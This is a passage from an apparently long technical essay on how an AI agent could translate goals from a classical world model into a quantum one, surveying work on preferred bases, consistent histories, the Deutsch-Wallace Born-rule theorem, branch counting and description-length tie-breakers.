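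Lewis's condition also needs a standard for "near enough", and the right standard can depend on the goal. Kuhn points out that chemists in 1750 considered being liquid essential to water, whereas H₂O can also be ice or steam. Suppose an agent has a goal from 1750 to keep a town's reservoir full of water. If it translates "water" as H₂O, it could be satisfied with a reservoir frozen solid. "Liquid H₂O" is closer to the old meaning and much better for a town that needs drinking water. If the goal were instead to store as much water as possible for the summer, "H₂O" would work just as well.

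## Finding the classical world inside a quantum state

An agent can translate "water" as H₂O because its new model still contains something the old word can refer to. A quantum model may contain no obvious counterpart, because in its simplest form it is one vector in an abstract space and a rule for how the vector changes, and neither is defined in terms of water, atoms or places. De Blanc's temperature agent would have to work out which features of the vector correspond to the room before it could determine how warm the room is.

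### What a quantum model contains

Physicists represent the state of a system by a *state vector*, ψ, which has length 1 and belongs to a *Hilbert space*. To write the vector in coordinates, one chooses a *basis*, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that serve as axes. For an idealised lamp with two basis vectors, ψ = *a*·Off + *b*·On, where *a* and *b* are complex numbers. If neither is zero, the lamp is in a *superposition* of Off and On. Someone who checks the lamp finds it on with probability |*b*|². The space itself gives no reason to prefer this basis to others, such as the one formed by (Off + On)/√2 and (Off − On)/√2.

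The *Hamiltonian*, H, is an operator that determines how the state changes: ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)ψ(0), where ħ is a constant of nature. The eigenvalues of H are the system's possible energies, called its *energy spectrum*. Describing a world with parts also requires a *factorization* of the Hilbert space, which splits it into smaller spaces, one for each part. Two parts are *entangled* if the state of the whole cannot be written as a separate vector for each part.

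Superpositions are detectable because their terms can interfere, as light from two slits does. *Decoherence* suppresses this interference in large objects. Suppose a dust grain is in a superposition of Left and Right. Air molecules bounce off it differently in the two positions, so the state of grain and air becomes *a*·Left·E_L + *b*·Right·E_R, where E_L and E_R are two states of the air. Any interference between the positions is now multiplied by the overlap of E_L and E_R. If each collision reduces the overlap by 1%, a thousand collisions reduce it to about 0.00004. The two terms, called *branches*, then evolve almost independently. According to Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, both are real.

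This suggests a translation map φ. If *x* is a classical arrangement of objects and |*x*⟩ is its basis vector, φ can map ψ to *x* with probability |⟨*x*|ψ⟩|². The translated utility is then Σ|⟨*x*|ψ⟩|²U(*x*), if the agent should weigh branches this way at all. But the agent can use this formula only if it knows which vectors represent classical arrangements.

Decoherence helps once the agent knows which part of the world is the system (the grain) and which is its environment (the air). Touil, Anza and colleagues (2022) prove in *Branching States as The Emergent Structure of a Quantum Universe* that the branching form is the only one compatible with zero "discord", a measure of how quantum the correlations between a system and its environment are. But Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* that the theory of decoherence assumes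 a particular factorization into subsystems.

### Tomorrow's world in today's vector

The physicists Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh hold that space, particles and everything else emerge from the state vector and the Hamiltonian alone, a view called Hilbert-space fundamentalism. Stoica (2021) argues in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* that this view cannot work.

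His main example uses the passage of time. Suppose the lamp is off at noon, and its Hamiltonian turns it on by one o'clock and off again by two. Let V be the operator that moves the state forward by an hour, and define a shifted basis by Off′ = V⁻¹Off and On′ = V⁻¹On. Two facts follow:

- V commutes with H, which means that the order in which one applies them makes no difference. H therefore has exactly the same matrix in the shifted basis as in the original one.
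- The component of the noon vector along On′ is ⟨V⁻¹On|ψ⟩ = ⟨On|Vψ⟩, which is the component that the one o'clock vector has along On.

So the noon vector describes a lamp that is off in the original basis and on in the shifted one. If the goal is to have the lamp on, the vector's utility is 0 under one map and 1 under the other. Shifting the basis by 20 minutes gives a utility of ¼, and shifting it by half an hour gives ½. The same construction works for the whole universe, where today's vector can describe tomorrow's world or last century's, depending on the shift.

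Stoica's general theorem covers any structure one might hope to derive from H and ψ, including space, a factorization or a preferred basis. He calls a structure *physically relevant* if it can distinguish some physically different states that H alone cannot, such as the lamp at noon and at one. He calls it *essentially unique* if all structures that meet the same conditions differ only in ways that have no physical meaning. The conditions may refer only to H, ψ and the structure, so they still hold if all three are transformed together. The proof takes the structure for a transformed state and transforms it back. This gives a structure for the original state that meets the same conditions but relates to the state differently. Therefore, no structure can be both physically relevant and essentially unique.

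H and ψ leave open more than which moment of a history is the present. An agent that wants the lamp on for half of all time would lose nothing if only the present moment were left open, but most shifts are not shifts in time. If all the energies of a system are different, multiplying each energy's component of the state by any complex number of size 1 leaves H unchanged. A system of ten two-state parts can have 1,024 energies, which allows 1,023 independent shifts that affect more than the overall phase of the vector. The passage of time is a single path through these shifts. The others lead to worlds that are neither past nor future, which Stoica calls "alternative realities".

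For some Hamiltonians, that path comes arbitrarily close to every shift, so every alternative is close to some moment of the same history. This requires energies with no simple numerical relations between them. Stoica thinks observation rules out this case for our universe, which seems to have an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, coinciding energies and continuous ranges of energy.

A similar freedom exists in classical mechanics. In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) note that four particles on a line that interact on contact can equally well be described as two particles in a plane with non-local interactions. Few people worry about this, because they take particles and positions to be part of the theory from the start.

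### What the energies determine

Cotler, Penington and Ranard give the strongest result on the other side. They look for a factorization in which the Hamiltonian is *local*, meaning it contains only interactions between small groups of parts. This is a natural property to look for because most pairs of everyday objects do not interact directly.

They note that, for ten two-state parts, a Hamiltonian with interactions between at most two parts at a time has 436 adjustable numbers but 1,024 energies, so almost no list of 1,024 energies fits any such Hamiltonian. If a list does fit one, it would be surprising if it also fitted a quite different one. They prove that if even one Hamiltonian in a given class of local Hamiltonians has a unique local factorization, then almost all in that class do.

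They did not prove that such a Hamiltonian exists in general, so they looked for examples by computer. They generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians for short chains in which each part interacts with its neighbours in the same way. For each one, they ran a single search, from a random starting point, for another Hamiltonian with the same energies. They found only trivial variants, and they conjecture that the result extends to larger systems.

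One exception is the Ising model, a chain of magnetic spins, which has at least two local descriptions. A spin in the second description represents whether two neighbouring spins in the first point the same way. A goal of making spin 3 point in a certain direction could therefore become a goal of making spins 3 and 4 point the same way.

Even without exceptions, the factorization would be unique only in a limited sense, because Cotler and colleagues count two factorizations as the same if H looks the same in both. They would therefore not distinguish the factorizations that Stoica's shifts produce. Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025), in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, use this to reconcile the two results. For a system of ten two-state parts whose energy levels are all distinct, the shifts that leave H unchanged have 1,024 parameters, including the overall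 phase. Soulas and colleagues' argument implies that the shifts that also leave the factorization unchanged have at most 11. So the energies can determine how the parts interact without determining which parts are entangled in the present state.

This matters for Carroll and Singh's reconstruction of space, which treats the parts as places and puts two places closer together the more information their states share. Soulas and colleagues point out that factorizations that Cotler and colleagues count as the same can produce different geometries, because ψ is entangled differently in each. A goal of keeping two objects a metre apart would then depend on which factorization the agent chose. A goal about a single spin has a further problem, because a factorization identifies the spin but not which of its directions counts as "up".

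### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Soulas and colleagues also argue that H and ψ together can single out one factorization. They assume that the number and sizes of the parts are known, that all energies differ, and that ψ has a component at every energy. Applying polynomials in H to ψ then produces every vector in the Hilbert space. At most one factorization fits once we specify how entangled each part must be in each of these vectors. They accept that this condition has less physical meaning than locality and offer it as a proof of principle.

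Stoica's reply, *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026), compares the construction to setting the masses of particles by hand and then claiming that they emerge. The comparison is fair as far as an agent's goal is concerned, because someone would have to supply an infinite list of entanglement values, and the obvious way to get that list is to already know the right factorization.

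Stoica's *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism* (2026) shortens his earlier argument to a few lines. If two pairs of H and ψ describe the same reality whenever a change of basis turns one into the other, then so do ψ(0) and ψ(t), because V turns one into the other. This would mean that the world never changes.

In the lamp example, suppose an agent uses the rule "choose the basis in which the state is Off". At noon this gives the right basis. If the agent applies the rule again at one o'clock, the basis has moved along with the state, so the lamp still counts as off. The utility is 0 forever, so a rule that picks out a unique basis at each moment can produce a degenerate map. Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, finds the same problem for factorizations: if H determined a unique one, its parts would never become entangled.

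The agent can avoid this by applying the rule once and keeping the result. Stoica objects that this singles out one moment as special and amounts to adding the basis to the theory. That objection is serious for a fundamental theory but matters much less for an agent, because an agent changes its model at a particular time and can remember what it chose.

### Searching for classical behaviour

Locality is only one property of ordinary objects. They also stay roughly where classical physics predicts, and their surroundings do not quickly blur them. Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, use these two properties to divide the world into a system and its environment. They look for the factorization in which some states of the system stay concentrated around a classical path and become entangled with the environment only slowly. To find it, they minimise a single quantity that combines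 the growth of entanglement and the spread of the state.

This is closer to what a goal about tables needs, because it looks for things that behave like tables. Stoica's theorem still applies if the criterion refers only to H and ψ. There is also evidence that unrelated factorizations can pass tests of this kind. Adil and colleagues searched fixed Hamiltonians numerically and found many factorizations with states that resist entanglement. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) describes a continuous family of factorizations for a single Hamiltonian with two position variables. Decoherence selects different positions in each factorization.

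An agent could rank the candidates by how classical they are and choose the best. As with the clocks, the difficulty is that some candidate always comes first. The ranking also depends on how the agent weighs slow entanglement against narrow spread, which the Hamiltonian does not determine.

### Incompatible histories

Choosing a factorization may not be enough either. The *consistent histories* approach describes a quantum system by sets of alternative histories, each a sequence of events such as "the grain was on the left at noon and on the right at one". A set is consistent if its histories do not interfere, so their probabilities add in the ordinary way. Many sets are consistent for the same H and ψ, and most pairs cannot be merged into a single consistent set.

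*On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* (Dowker and Kent, 1996) shows that a set of histories describing ordinary objects up to the present can continue in incompatible ways, some of them nothing like classical physics. The formalism contains no principle that favours the classical continuation. An agent that wants a room to be at 20°C next week could therefore choose a consistent description of next week that contains no rooms.

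The choice of consistent set can also change whether a past goal counts as achieved. In an example due to Yakir Aharonov and Lev Vaidman, a particle starts in the state (A + B + C)/√3, where A, B and C are three boxes, and a later measurement finds it in (A + B − C)/√3. The amplitudes for going from the first state to the second through A, B and C are ⅓, ⅓ and −⅓. One consistent set distinguishes only whether the particle was in A or not. The amplitude for "not in A" is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, so the particle was certainly in A. Another set distinguishes only whether it was in B or not, and by the same calculation it was certainly in B. A goal of keeping the particle in A was therefore fully achieved according to the first set and failed completely according to the second.

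In *Consistent Sets Yield Contrary Inferences in Quantum Theory*, Kent considers such results a serious flaw in the approach. *Choice of Consistent Family, and Quantum Incompatibility* answers that one may not combine conclusions from incompatible sets, so nobody can infer that the particle was in both boxes. This rule prevents a contradiction, but it doesn't tell an agent which set to use when evaluating its goal. *Incompatible Multiple Consistent Sets of Histories and Measures of Quantumness* (2017) reports that defenders of the approach usually decline to say which set is realised. It adds that the oddity reflects quantum physics itself and would appear in any approach.

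### Patterns without a unique basis

The philosopher David Wallace thinks it is a mistake to demand a unique basis. In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), he treats tables, people and branches as patterns in the quantum state. He borrows a criterion from Daniel Dennett, roughly that a pattern is real if theories that mention it explain and predict things better than we otherwise could. By this standard, physicists do not need an exact list of branches, just as biologists do not need an exact boundary between a tiger and its surroundings to study tigers.

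This removes a good deal of ambiguity. Decoherence favours states in which objects have fairly definite positions and momenta, but it doesn't determine exactly how finely to divide those states. If one agent rounds positions to the nearest micrometre and another to the nearest two micrometres, they get slightly different branches but agree about whether the lamp is on. For most goals about large objects, all these maps give practically the same utility. A goal that depends on the number of branches would be harder to translate, because on Wallace's view there is no definite number.

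Stoica's shifts are different, because a one-hour shift changes whether the lamp is on. But Wallace's argument starts from more than the state vector. Stoica counts Wallace among those who regard space and a factorization as prerequisites, and cites him for deriving the classical world from the state, the subsystems and the observables together, so their positions are largely compatible. *The preferred basis problem in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) is more critical of the many-worlds view. It concludes that decoherence does not solve the problem of choosing a basis, and that the interpretation has to add something to pure quantum mechanics.

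Dennett's criterion alone would not exclude the shifted world. Someone who described the state in the shifted basis would find lamps there too, and could predict them just as well. But they could not check those predictions, because their eyes respond to the lamp in the original basis.

### Assumptions that restore a map

*What makes you an observer?* (2025) proposes the most direct remedy, which is to make a set of preferred observables part of the theory. An observable is an operator that represents something measurable, such as a particle's position. Cotler and colleagues explain that specifying the observables of each part also determines exactly one factorization, provided that measurements on different parts do not disturb one another, the parts share no non-trivial observables, and all the observables together generate every operator on the Hilbert space.

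For an agent, this is hardly an extra assumption. A world model in de Blanc's sense includes a matrix of probabilities for what the agent will observe in each state, and H and ψ alone do not supply these probabilities. The agent could not have gained experimental evidence for H and ψ without knowing which operator its thermometer measured. Once the model includes the agent's observables, a shift counts as an automorphism only if it leaves them unchanged as well. If the agent can see whether the lamp is on, the one-hour shift is not an automorphism, because it exchanges On and Off, and neither is any other shift that would change the lamp's translated utility.

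Accepting every basis instead would be a poor solution. According to Stoica, the philosopher Simon Saunders suggested that a believer in many worlds could regard all the shifted worlds as equally real. If an agent then averaged its utility over all the shifts, the lamp would have a utility of ½ at every moment. More generally, when all the energies differ, the average depends only on how much of ψ lies at each energy. These amounts never change in a closed system, so the agent's utility would stay constant whatever happened.

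Stoica considers keeping only the worlds in which entropy was low in the past, as it was in ours. He finds that infinitely many would remain, because any such condition that refers only to H and ψ still holds after the shifts.

Observables leave some goals ambiguous. Suppose a second lamp is sealed in a box and never affects anything the agent can observe. Shifting the basis for that lamp alone changes neither H nor any observable, so "the sealed lamp is on" has a continuous range of translations. The agent can still resolve the ambiguity if it knows that the lamp was off when it changed models, because the lamp is off at that moment only in the original basis or an equivalent one. Without that knowledge, it would have to open the box to choose a translation.

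## How preferences should weigh quantum branches

Suppose the agent has chosen a basis, even though the quantum state and the Hamiltonian don't determine a unique one, and can tell which parts of the state describe a lit lamp. Suppose it also accepts Everett's view that every branch is real. Its old utility function takes a single outcome as input, with U(On) = 1 and U(Off) = 0. But the state √(2/3)·On + √(1/3)·Off contains both outcomes, and whoever specified the goal never decided what such a state was worth.

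The standard answer is to average the branches' utilities, using their squared amplitudes as *weights*, which gives 2/3 here. The *Born rule* treats these weights as probabilities. In an ordinary gamble, though, only one outcome happens, and the agent averages because it doesn't know which one. An agent that accepts Everett's interpretation can know the whole state and still have two real outcomes to weigh against each other, so it needs a different reason to average.

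### The Deutsch-Wallace theorem

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that principles of rational choice supply this reason. His proof tacitly assumed *measurement neutrality*, meaning that an agent doesn't care how a device carries out a given measurement. Wallace defended the proof in *Everettian Rationality* and later replaced it with one that starts from weaker assumptions. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) explains that measurement neutrality follows from the later theorem and is no longer an axiom. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) identifies some problems in the later proof and suggests corrections.

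In Wallace's *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), an agent knows that the Everett interpretation is correct and knows the quantum state of its own branch. The agent ranks *acts*, each of which consists of preparing a system, measuring it, and giving rewards that depend on the result. These are all physical processes, so one operator on the Hilbert space can represent the whole act. A *reward* is a set of large-scale situations that the agent considers equally good, such as those in which it receives a million dollars by cheque, whatever the cheque's colour.

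Some of the axioms guarantee that the agent has enough acts to choose from. It can obtain any reward in all its branches, split a branch into parts with any weights, and erase the record of a result while keeping the reward. The other axioms restrict its preferences:

- *Ordering*: its preferences form a consistent ranking.
- *Diachronic consistency*: if its later selves in every branch would prefer one continuation to another, so does the agent now.
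- *Microstate indifference*: it doesn't care about microscopic details within a large-scale situation.
- *Branching indifference*: it doesn't care whether a branch splits, as long as the rewards stay the same.
- *State supervenience*: its preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which they leave its branch.
- *Continuity*: a sufficiently small change to two acts never reverses its preference between them.

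The proof begins with equal amplitudes. Suppose the agent measures a particle's spin, which comes out up or down with equal weight. One act lights the lamp if the result is up, and another lights it if the result is down. In every branch, the later self can erase the record of the spin and leave only the lamp, on or off. Both acts then produce the same state, so by state supervenience they are equally good when followed by erasure. The later selves don't mind the erasure, even if it causes branching, so by diachronic consistency the agent doesn't mind it now. The two original acts must therefore be equally good.

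If the lamp is on with weight 2/3 and off with weight 1/3, the later self in the On branch can measure an unrelated particle that has two equally weighted results. This creates two On branches, each with amplitude √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3). There are now three branches of weight 1/3, and the lamp is on in two of them. Again the later self doesn't mind, so the original act is exactly as good as one that has three equally weighted results and lights the lamp for two of them.

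The same method works for weights that are not simple fractions. If two acts give a reward the same total weight but spread it over different branches, the agent can split each act's branches in the same proportions as the other act's branches. Both acts then have the same list of branch weights, so only the total weight of each reward matters. With two possible rewards, the agent prefers the act that gives more weight to the better one.

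The last step is to define utilities. Suppose the lamp can also be dim, which is better than off and worse than on. Wallace defines the utility of Dim as the weight *u* at which the agent is indifferent between a dim lamp in every branch and a split with weight *u* on On and the rest on Off. If *u* is 0.4, an act that gives On, Dim and Off weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ is as good as a split with weight ½ + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.6 on On. This is the sum of each outcome's utility times its weight, where On has utility 1 and Off has utility 0.

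### Counting branches

An alternative is to treat all branches equally, since all of them are real and nobody inside a branch can feel its weight. The lamp then has a value of ½, because it is on in one of the two branches. But suppose someone in the Off branch measures a particle's spin, which has no effect on the lamp.

| Stage | Branches | Weight of On | Share of branches with the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
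| After the first measurement | On; Off | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| After the second measurement | On; Off and up; Off and down | 2/3 | 1/3 |

An agent that counts branches would prefer the first measurement to a dim lamp worth 0.4 in every branch, but would change its mind if it learned that someone will later measure the particle. It could also raise the value of its plan as close to 1 as it liked by having particles measured repeatedly in the On branch.

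Wallace shows that counting branches cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency. The proof relies mainly on these two axioms because together they let the agent divide a heavy branch into pieces without changing its value. They also exclude stranger rules. The philosopher David Albert suggested, as a deliberately absurd counterexample, that an agent might multiply each branch's weight by the agent's body mass there, because there is more of the agent in branches where its mass is greater. Such an agent would want its later selves to gain weight in the good branches and diet in the bad ones, but those later selves would not want to do either.

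A defender of counting will ask why an agent must be indifferent to branching. Wallace answers that branching happens constantly, mostly without anyone's control, so nobody could act on a preference about it. He also holds that branches have no definite number, because how finely to divide the state is partly arbitrary. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, adds that decoherence selects a basis only approximately, and that a slightly rotated basis can contain a very different number of branches with almost the same total weights. She also argues that branching is usually continuous, since it often depends on a position, which can vary by any amount.

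Some philosophers still defend branch counting. Dizadji-Bahmani does so in *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*, and has argued elsewhere that Wallace fails to show that indifference to branching is rational. Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, avoids the inconsistency in the table with a version of counting in which an agent sets its degree of belief about a result by counting the branches that exist when it observes the result. The agent should give On a probability of ½ if it will look at the lamp before the second measurement, and 1/3 if it will keep its eyes closed until afterwards.

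Khawaja supports this rule with an argument about accuracy. Suppose all the agent's successors believe to degree δ that the lamp is on. A standard measure of the error is (1 − δ)² where the lamp is on and δ² where it is off. With one branch of each kind, the total error is smallest at δ = ½. But if the agent weights the errors by squared amplitude, the total becomes ⅔(1 − δ)² + ⅓δ², which is smallest at δ = ⅔, so the argument depends on whether the errors should be weighted.

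Khawaja argues against weighting a successor's suffering by the weight of its branch. A low-weight branch contains the same neurons and the same pain as a high-weight one, so it is hard to see why the suffering should matter less there. This is a serious point, but it doesn't make counting branches a good way to translate most goals. Khawaja suggests that, for benefits other than accuracy, the agent should count branches at the moment it receives and uses up the benefit. A goal of keeping a lamp on has no such moment, and the number of branches keeps changing while the lamp is on.

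Khawaja also denies that a vague number of branches makes counting meaningless. Objective chances may be vague too, and people would still base their beliefs on them. An agent could adopt a range of probabilities that covers every acceptable way of dividing the branches. This is coherent, but if Greaves is right that different divisions give very different proportions, the range could be so wide that the agent could rarely use it to decide what to do.

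### Counts that agree with the weights

Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, revives branch counting in a form that agrees with the Born rule. According to Khawaja's account, the method divides the state into branches of equal amplitude and counts them. In the lamp example, this gives two On branches and one Off branch, each of weight 1/3. The second measurement splits the Off branch into two branches of weight 1/6, so the On part must be divided into four branches of that weight. The lamp is then on in four of the six branches, which is still 2/3.

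Khawaja objects that decoherence already determines, at least roughly, what counts as a branch, and that nothing makes those branches equal in amplitude. Saunders replies that ordinary counting is discontinuous, because Off keeps its full share of the branches as its amplitude shrinks towards zero, then loses all of it at exactly zero. Khawaja doesn't see why this should be a problem for physics, since the state evolves the same way however anyone counts.

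The discontinuity is a practical problem for an agent, however, because no real device prepares a state perfectly. If a lamp's state has weight 0.999999 for On and the rest for Off, an agent that counts the two branches equally values it at ½, but values a perfect lamp at 1. The agent's choices would then depend on whether a trace of Off is present, which it could never verify.

*Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) considers Saunders's rule a step in the right direction, but argues that giving branches equal probabilities needs some physical basis, and that merely not knowing which branch one is in doesn't provide it. *Local theories with parallel realities and the epistemic view* (2025) adopts the rule and points out that it reproduces the Born rule exactly only in the limit of infinitely many branches, because the ratio between two weights can be irrational. A derivation by Sebens and Carroll,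 which starts from an observer who has branched but hasn't yet looked at the result, has a similar restriction. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) reports that it is strictly valid only if the ratios of the amplitudes are square roots of rational numbers.

*On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) describes another way to make counting work, which is to count worlds instead of branches. In the theory it considers, a *world* is a definite arrangement of all the particles that moves along its own path, and a branch can contain many worlds. The fraction of worlds that enter a branch equals the branch's squared amplitude. If there were 300 worlds, the first measurement would send 200 of them into the On branch and 100 into the Off branch. The second measurement would divide only the 100 worlds in the Off branch into smaller groups. An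 agent that believed this theory could count worlds without contradicting the Born rule, but it would need a reason to believe that the worlds exist.

### Weights as degrees of care

The weights in the theorem need an interpretation that makes sense for an agent that isn't uncertain about anything. Greaves argues that someone about to measure a spin has no uncertainty, because she knows she will have one successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down". She has the same reasons to care about each successor as someone with a single future self has to care about that self. On this view, a branch's weight is how much she should care about it, and the weights together form a *caring measure*.

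Suppose that if she signs a form, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither will get anything. With utilities of −1 for olives, 0 for nothing and 1 for chocolate, she should sign exactly when the spin-down branch has the greater weight.

The measure can apply to more than the agent's own successors. *Decisions, Decisions* (Price 2008) criticizes the approach but notes that if it works at all, it works for anything in the branches that the agent cares about. This matters for translating goals because many goals concern lamps or strangers, and some agents may not expect to exist when the outcome occurs.

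Greaves thinks Deutsch's proof is less persuasive on this reading. Two ways of measuring the same quantity can leave different numbers of successors, so an agent that cares about those numbers has no reason to accept measurement neutrality and would also reject Wallace's branching indifference. Greaves rejects caring equally about every successor because the number of successors is undefined, and she finds it very hard to construct any other systematic rule that depends only on the physics. She therefore recommends accepting the Born rule as close to a basic principle of rationality, much as people accept without proof that they should care about their own futures.

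### Caring about how goods are spread

Price's main objection is that Everett's theory gives agents something new to have preferences about. All the branches are real in Everett's theory, so an agent can care about how good and bad outcomes are distributed across them, whereas in a one-world theory the outcomes that don't happen don't exist. A rule to maximise a weighted sum is itself a preference about the whole collection of branches, and Price denies that rationality requires it.

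Price asks the reader to imagine losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to copy the remaining leg and attach the copy, and the operation seems worth a small risk. The patient then learns that the clinic will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price finds the operation much less attractive now, and no more attractive if the other ward is in a branch with very low weight. People ignore an unlikely victim in an ordinary gamble because he probably won't exist, but in Everett's theory he does exist, however low the weight of his branch.

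Wallace replies that an ordinary utility function can capture much of this concern. An agent that dreads terrible outcomes can give them a very low utility, and will then refuse most plans that produce them in any branch. It can't refuse every plan that gives any weight to a terrible outcome, because that would violate continuity. Wallace considers the physical case for continuity very strong, but adds that one could drop it and extend the theorem to infinite utilities, using more complicated mathematics. Such a rule would also be nearly useless in practice, since almost any act gives some tiny weight to disaster.

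A second example from Price is harder to accommodate. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would consider it unjust. If the children are replaced with successors in seven equally weighted branches, every utility function that increases with money within each branch ranks the unequal distribution higher, so adjusting the utilities cannot express a preference for equality here.

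Whether this preference is irrational depends on what the successors want. If each cares only about its own branch, the six will accept the extra $100, and the earlier agent would have to stop them, which violates diachronic consistency. If they share its concern for equality, they will refuse the money, and the earlier and later selves will not conflict. But Wallace's framework excludes such successors, because it lets their preferences depend only on the state of their own branch. Price says that it rules out such agents "by fiat", and he seems to be right about this. The theorem applies only to agents who have no concerns that span branches, such as equality between them, and it gives agents who do have such concerns no reason to drop them.

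Greaves has suggested that equality matters between different people but not between branches, because all the successors are the agent itself. Price answers that decision theory deals with what an agent cares about when it chooses, whoever benefits. Greaves's distinction also doesn't apply if the goal concerns other people's welfare.

The agent also has an evidential reason to take the weights seriously. Without them, Everett's theory predicts only that every possible result occurs in some branch, so hardly any experiment could count for or against it. An agent that adopted a quantum model because of experiments has therefore already used the weights to decide what to believe. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) similarly argues that an observation doesn't strongly support the theory merely because some low-weight branch contains it.

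*Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) says that Wallace's theorem solves only the practical problem of how agents who already believe in branching should pursue their ends, not this evidential problem. But March argues in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace theorem redundant?* that Everett's theory needs the theorem to predict the Born rule at all. On either view, an agent can use branch weights to judge evidence without being obliged to use them when comparing one successor's pain with another's pleasure.

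### Which old preferences carry over

Goals about what happens within a world carry over best. If the agent accepts Wallace's axioms, it must rank acts by expected utility, weighted by squared amplitude, and its utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. But the theorem derives this function from the agent's preferences about branching, so it need not equal the old U. An agent that used the square root of U would also satisfy every axiom. If U assigns a dim lamp 0.4, this agent would value it at √0.4, or about 0.63, and prefer it to an even split between On and Off, while an agent that kept U would prefer the split.

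To keep U itself, the agent must also treat a branch of weight *w* as it used to treat an outcome of probability *w*. This is a small step for an agent that already used the Born rule in a one-world quantum theory, since all its choices stay the same, and it is the natural default for an agent whose old model was classical. It isn't compulsory, though, and Wallace allows an agent to revise its utilities after considering the ethics of branching.

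Preferences for variety across branches have no unique translation. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in half the branches and history in the other half. A weighted average of the two utilities can't represent this preference, because it can't exceed both of them. Wallace asks whether the successor who gets history would rather switch to physics. If so, the preference violates diachronic consistency. If not, "history, while another successor studies physics" is a separate reward with a higher utility of its own. The old utility function doesn't determine how high, because the old model contained no such state.

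Goals about existence and number are ambiguous in another way, because they have two readings that are equivalent only in a one-world model. Suppose the goal is that at least one copy of a rare book survives, and a fire will destroy every copy in branches with a total weight of 0.9. If the goal applies within each branch, its value is 0.1. If it requires only that a copy survive in at least one branch, it is already met, and the agent has no reason to put the fire out.

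A goal of having as many copies as possible can become a goal of maximizing the weighted average number of copies per branch, which is well defined. If Wallace and Greaves are right that there is no definite number of branches, the total number of copies across all branches is not well defined. In the theory with discrete worlds, the total would be well defined, and it would rank all plans in the same order as the weighted average as long as the number of worlds stayed fixed.

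## Choosing the simplest map

If several maps preserve predictions equally well, an agent needs a *tie-breaker* to choose among them. Simplicity is an obvious candidate. Colthurst listed it among his meta-preferences, and scientists often use it to choose between theories that fit the same data.

Choosing the simplest map rules out most absurd translations because they take too long to write down. Suppose the new model has ten hidden bits, and so 1,024 states, while the old model has two states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to send each new state to an old one. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one map in 2⁹²⁴ has a program that short. For almost all the others, the shortest program is about as long as a list of the answers for every state, while "the old bit is the first new bit" takes a much shorter program.

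### Description length

The *description length* (or Kolmogorov complexity) of a map φ, written K_L(φ), is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes φ in a programming language L. The agent already has both models, so the program can use either of them without adding the model's bits to its own length. One can then weight each map by 2^(−K_L(φ)). This is the probability of writing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every additional bit halves the weight.

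Changing the language changes the lengths, but only by a limited amount. Suppose someone has written an interpreter in L that runs programs written in another language, M, and that the interpreter is *c* bits long. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest M program for φ gives an L program for φ, so K_L(φ) is at most K_M(φ) + *c*. An interpreter in the other direction gives the opposite bound. If *c* is the length of the longer interpreter, then for every map

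|K_L(φ) − K_M(φ)| ≤ *c*.

This is the *invariance theorem*. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that the constant can still matter. For two fixed languages, it becomes negligible relative to the length of the data as the data grows. But for a single given string, the difference between two languages can be any size, depending on which languages one picks. A designer choosing a language for comparing translation maps faces the second situation, because the maps do not grow.

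Since each length can change by *c*, the gap between two maps can change by 2*c*. If *c* is 500 bits, the same map is simpler in both languages whenever the gap exceeds 1,000 bits. The agent can therefore reject a map with 10,000 bits of arbitrary exceptions in either language, but its choice between maps that differ by a few bits may depend on the language. The agent also cannot calculate description lengths in general. It can find a short program for a map, but usually cannot prove that no shorter one exists, so its choice between maps of similar length may also depend on where it happened to search.

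### The glider maximizer

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), a forum post by Vanessa Kosoy under the name Squark, uses description length without choosing a single map. Kosoy's example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each full or empty. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A *glider* is a pattern of five full cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

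The glider maximizer is an agent that lives in this grid. Its utility function counts the gliders at each time *t* in the region the agent can influence, multiplies each count by βᵗ, where β is between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. Kosoy wants to release the agent into an unknown universe, where it would have to look for the Game of Life instead of assuming that it lives there.

Kosoy represents every possible universe as an infinite string of bits. A fixed encoding, *f*, pairs each string with one history of the grid, including histories that break the rules of the game. The new utility function uses *f* to convert a string into a history, rewards gliders among the cells that obey the rules, and subtracts a penalty for cells that don't.

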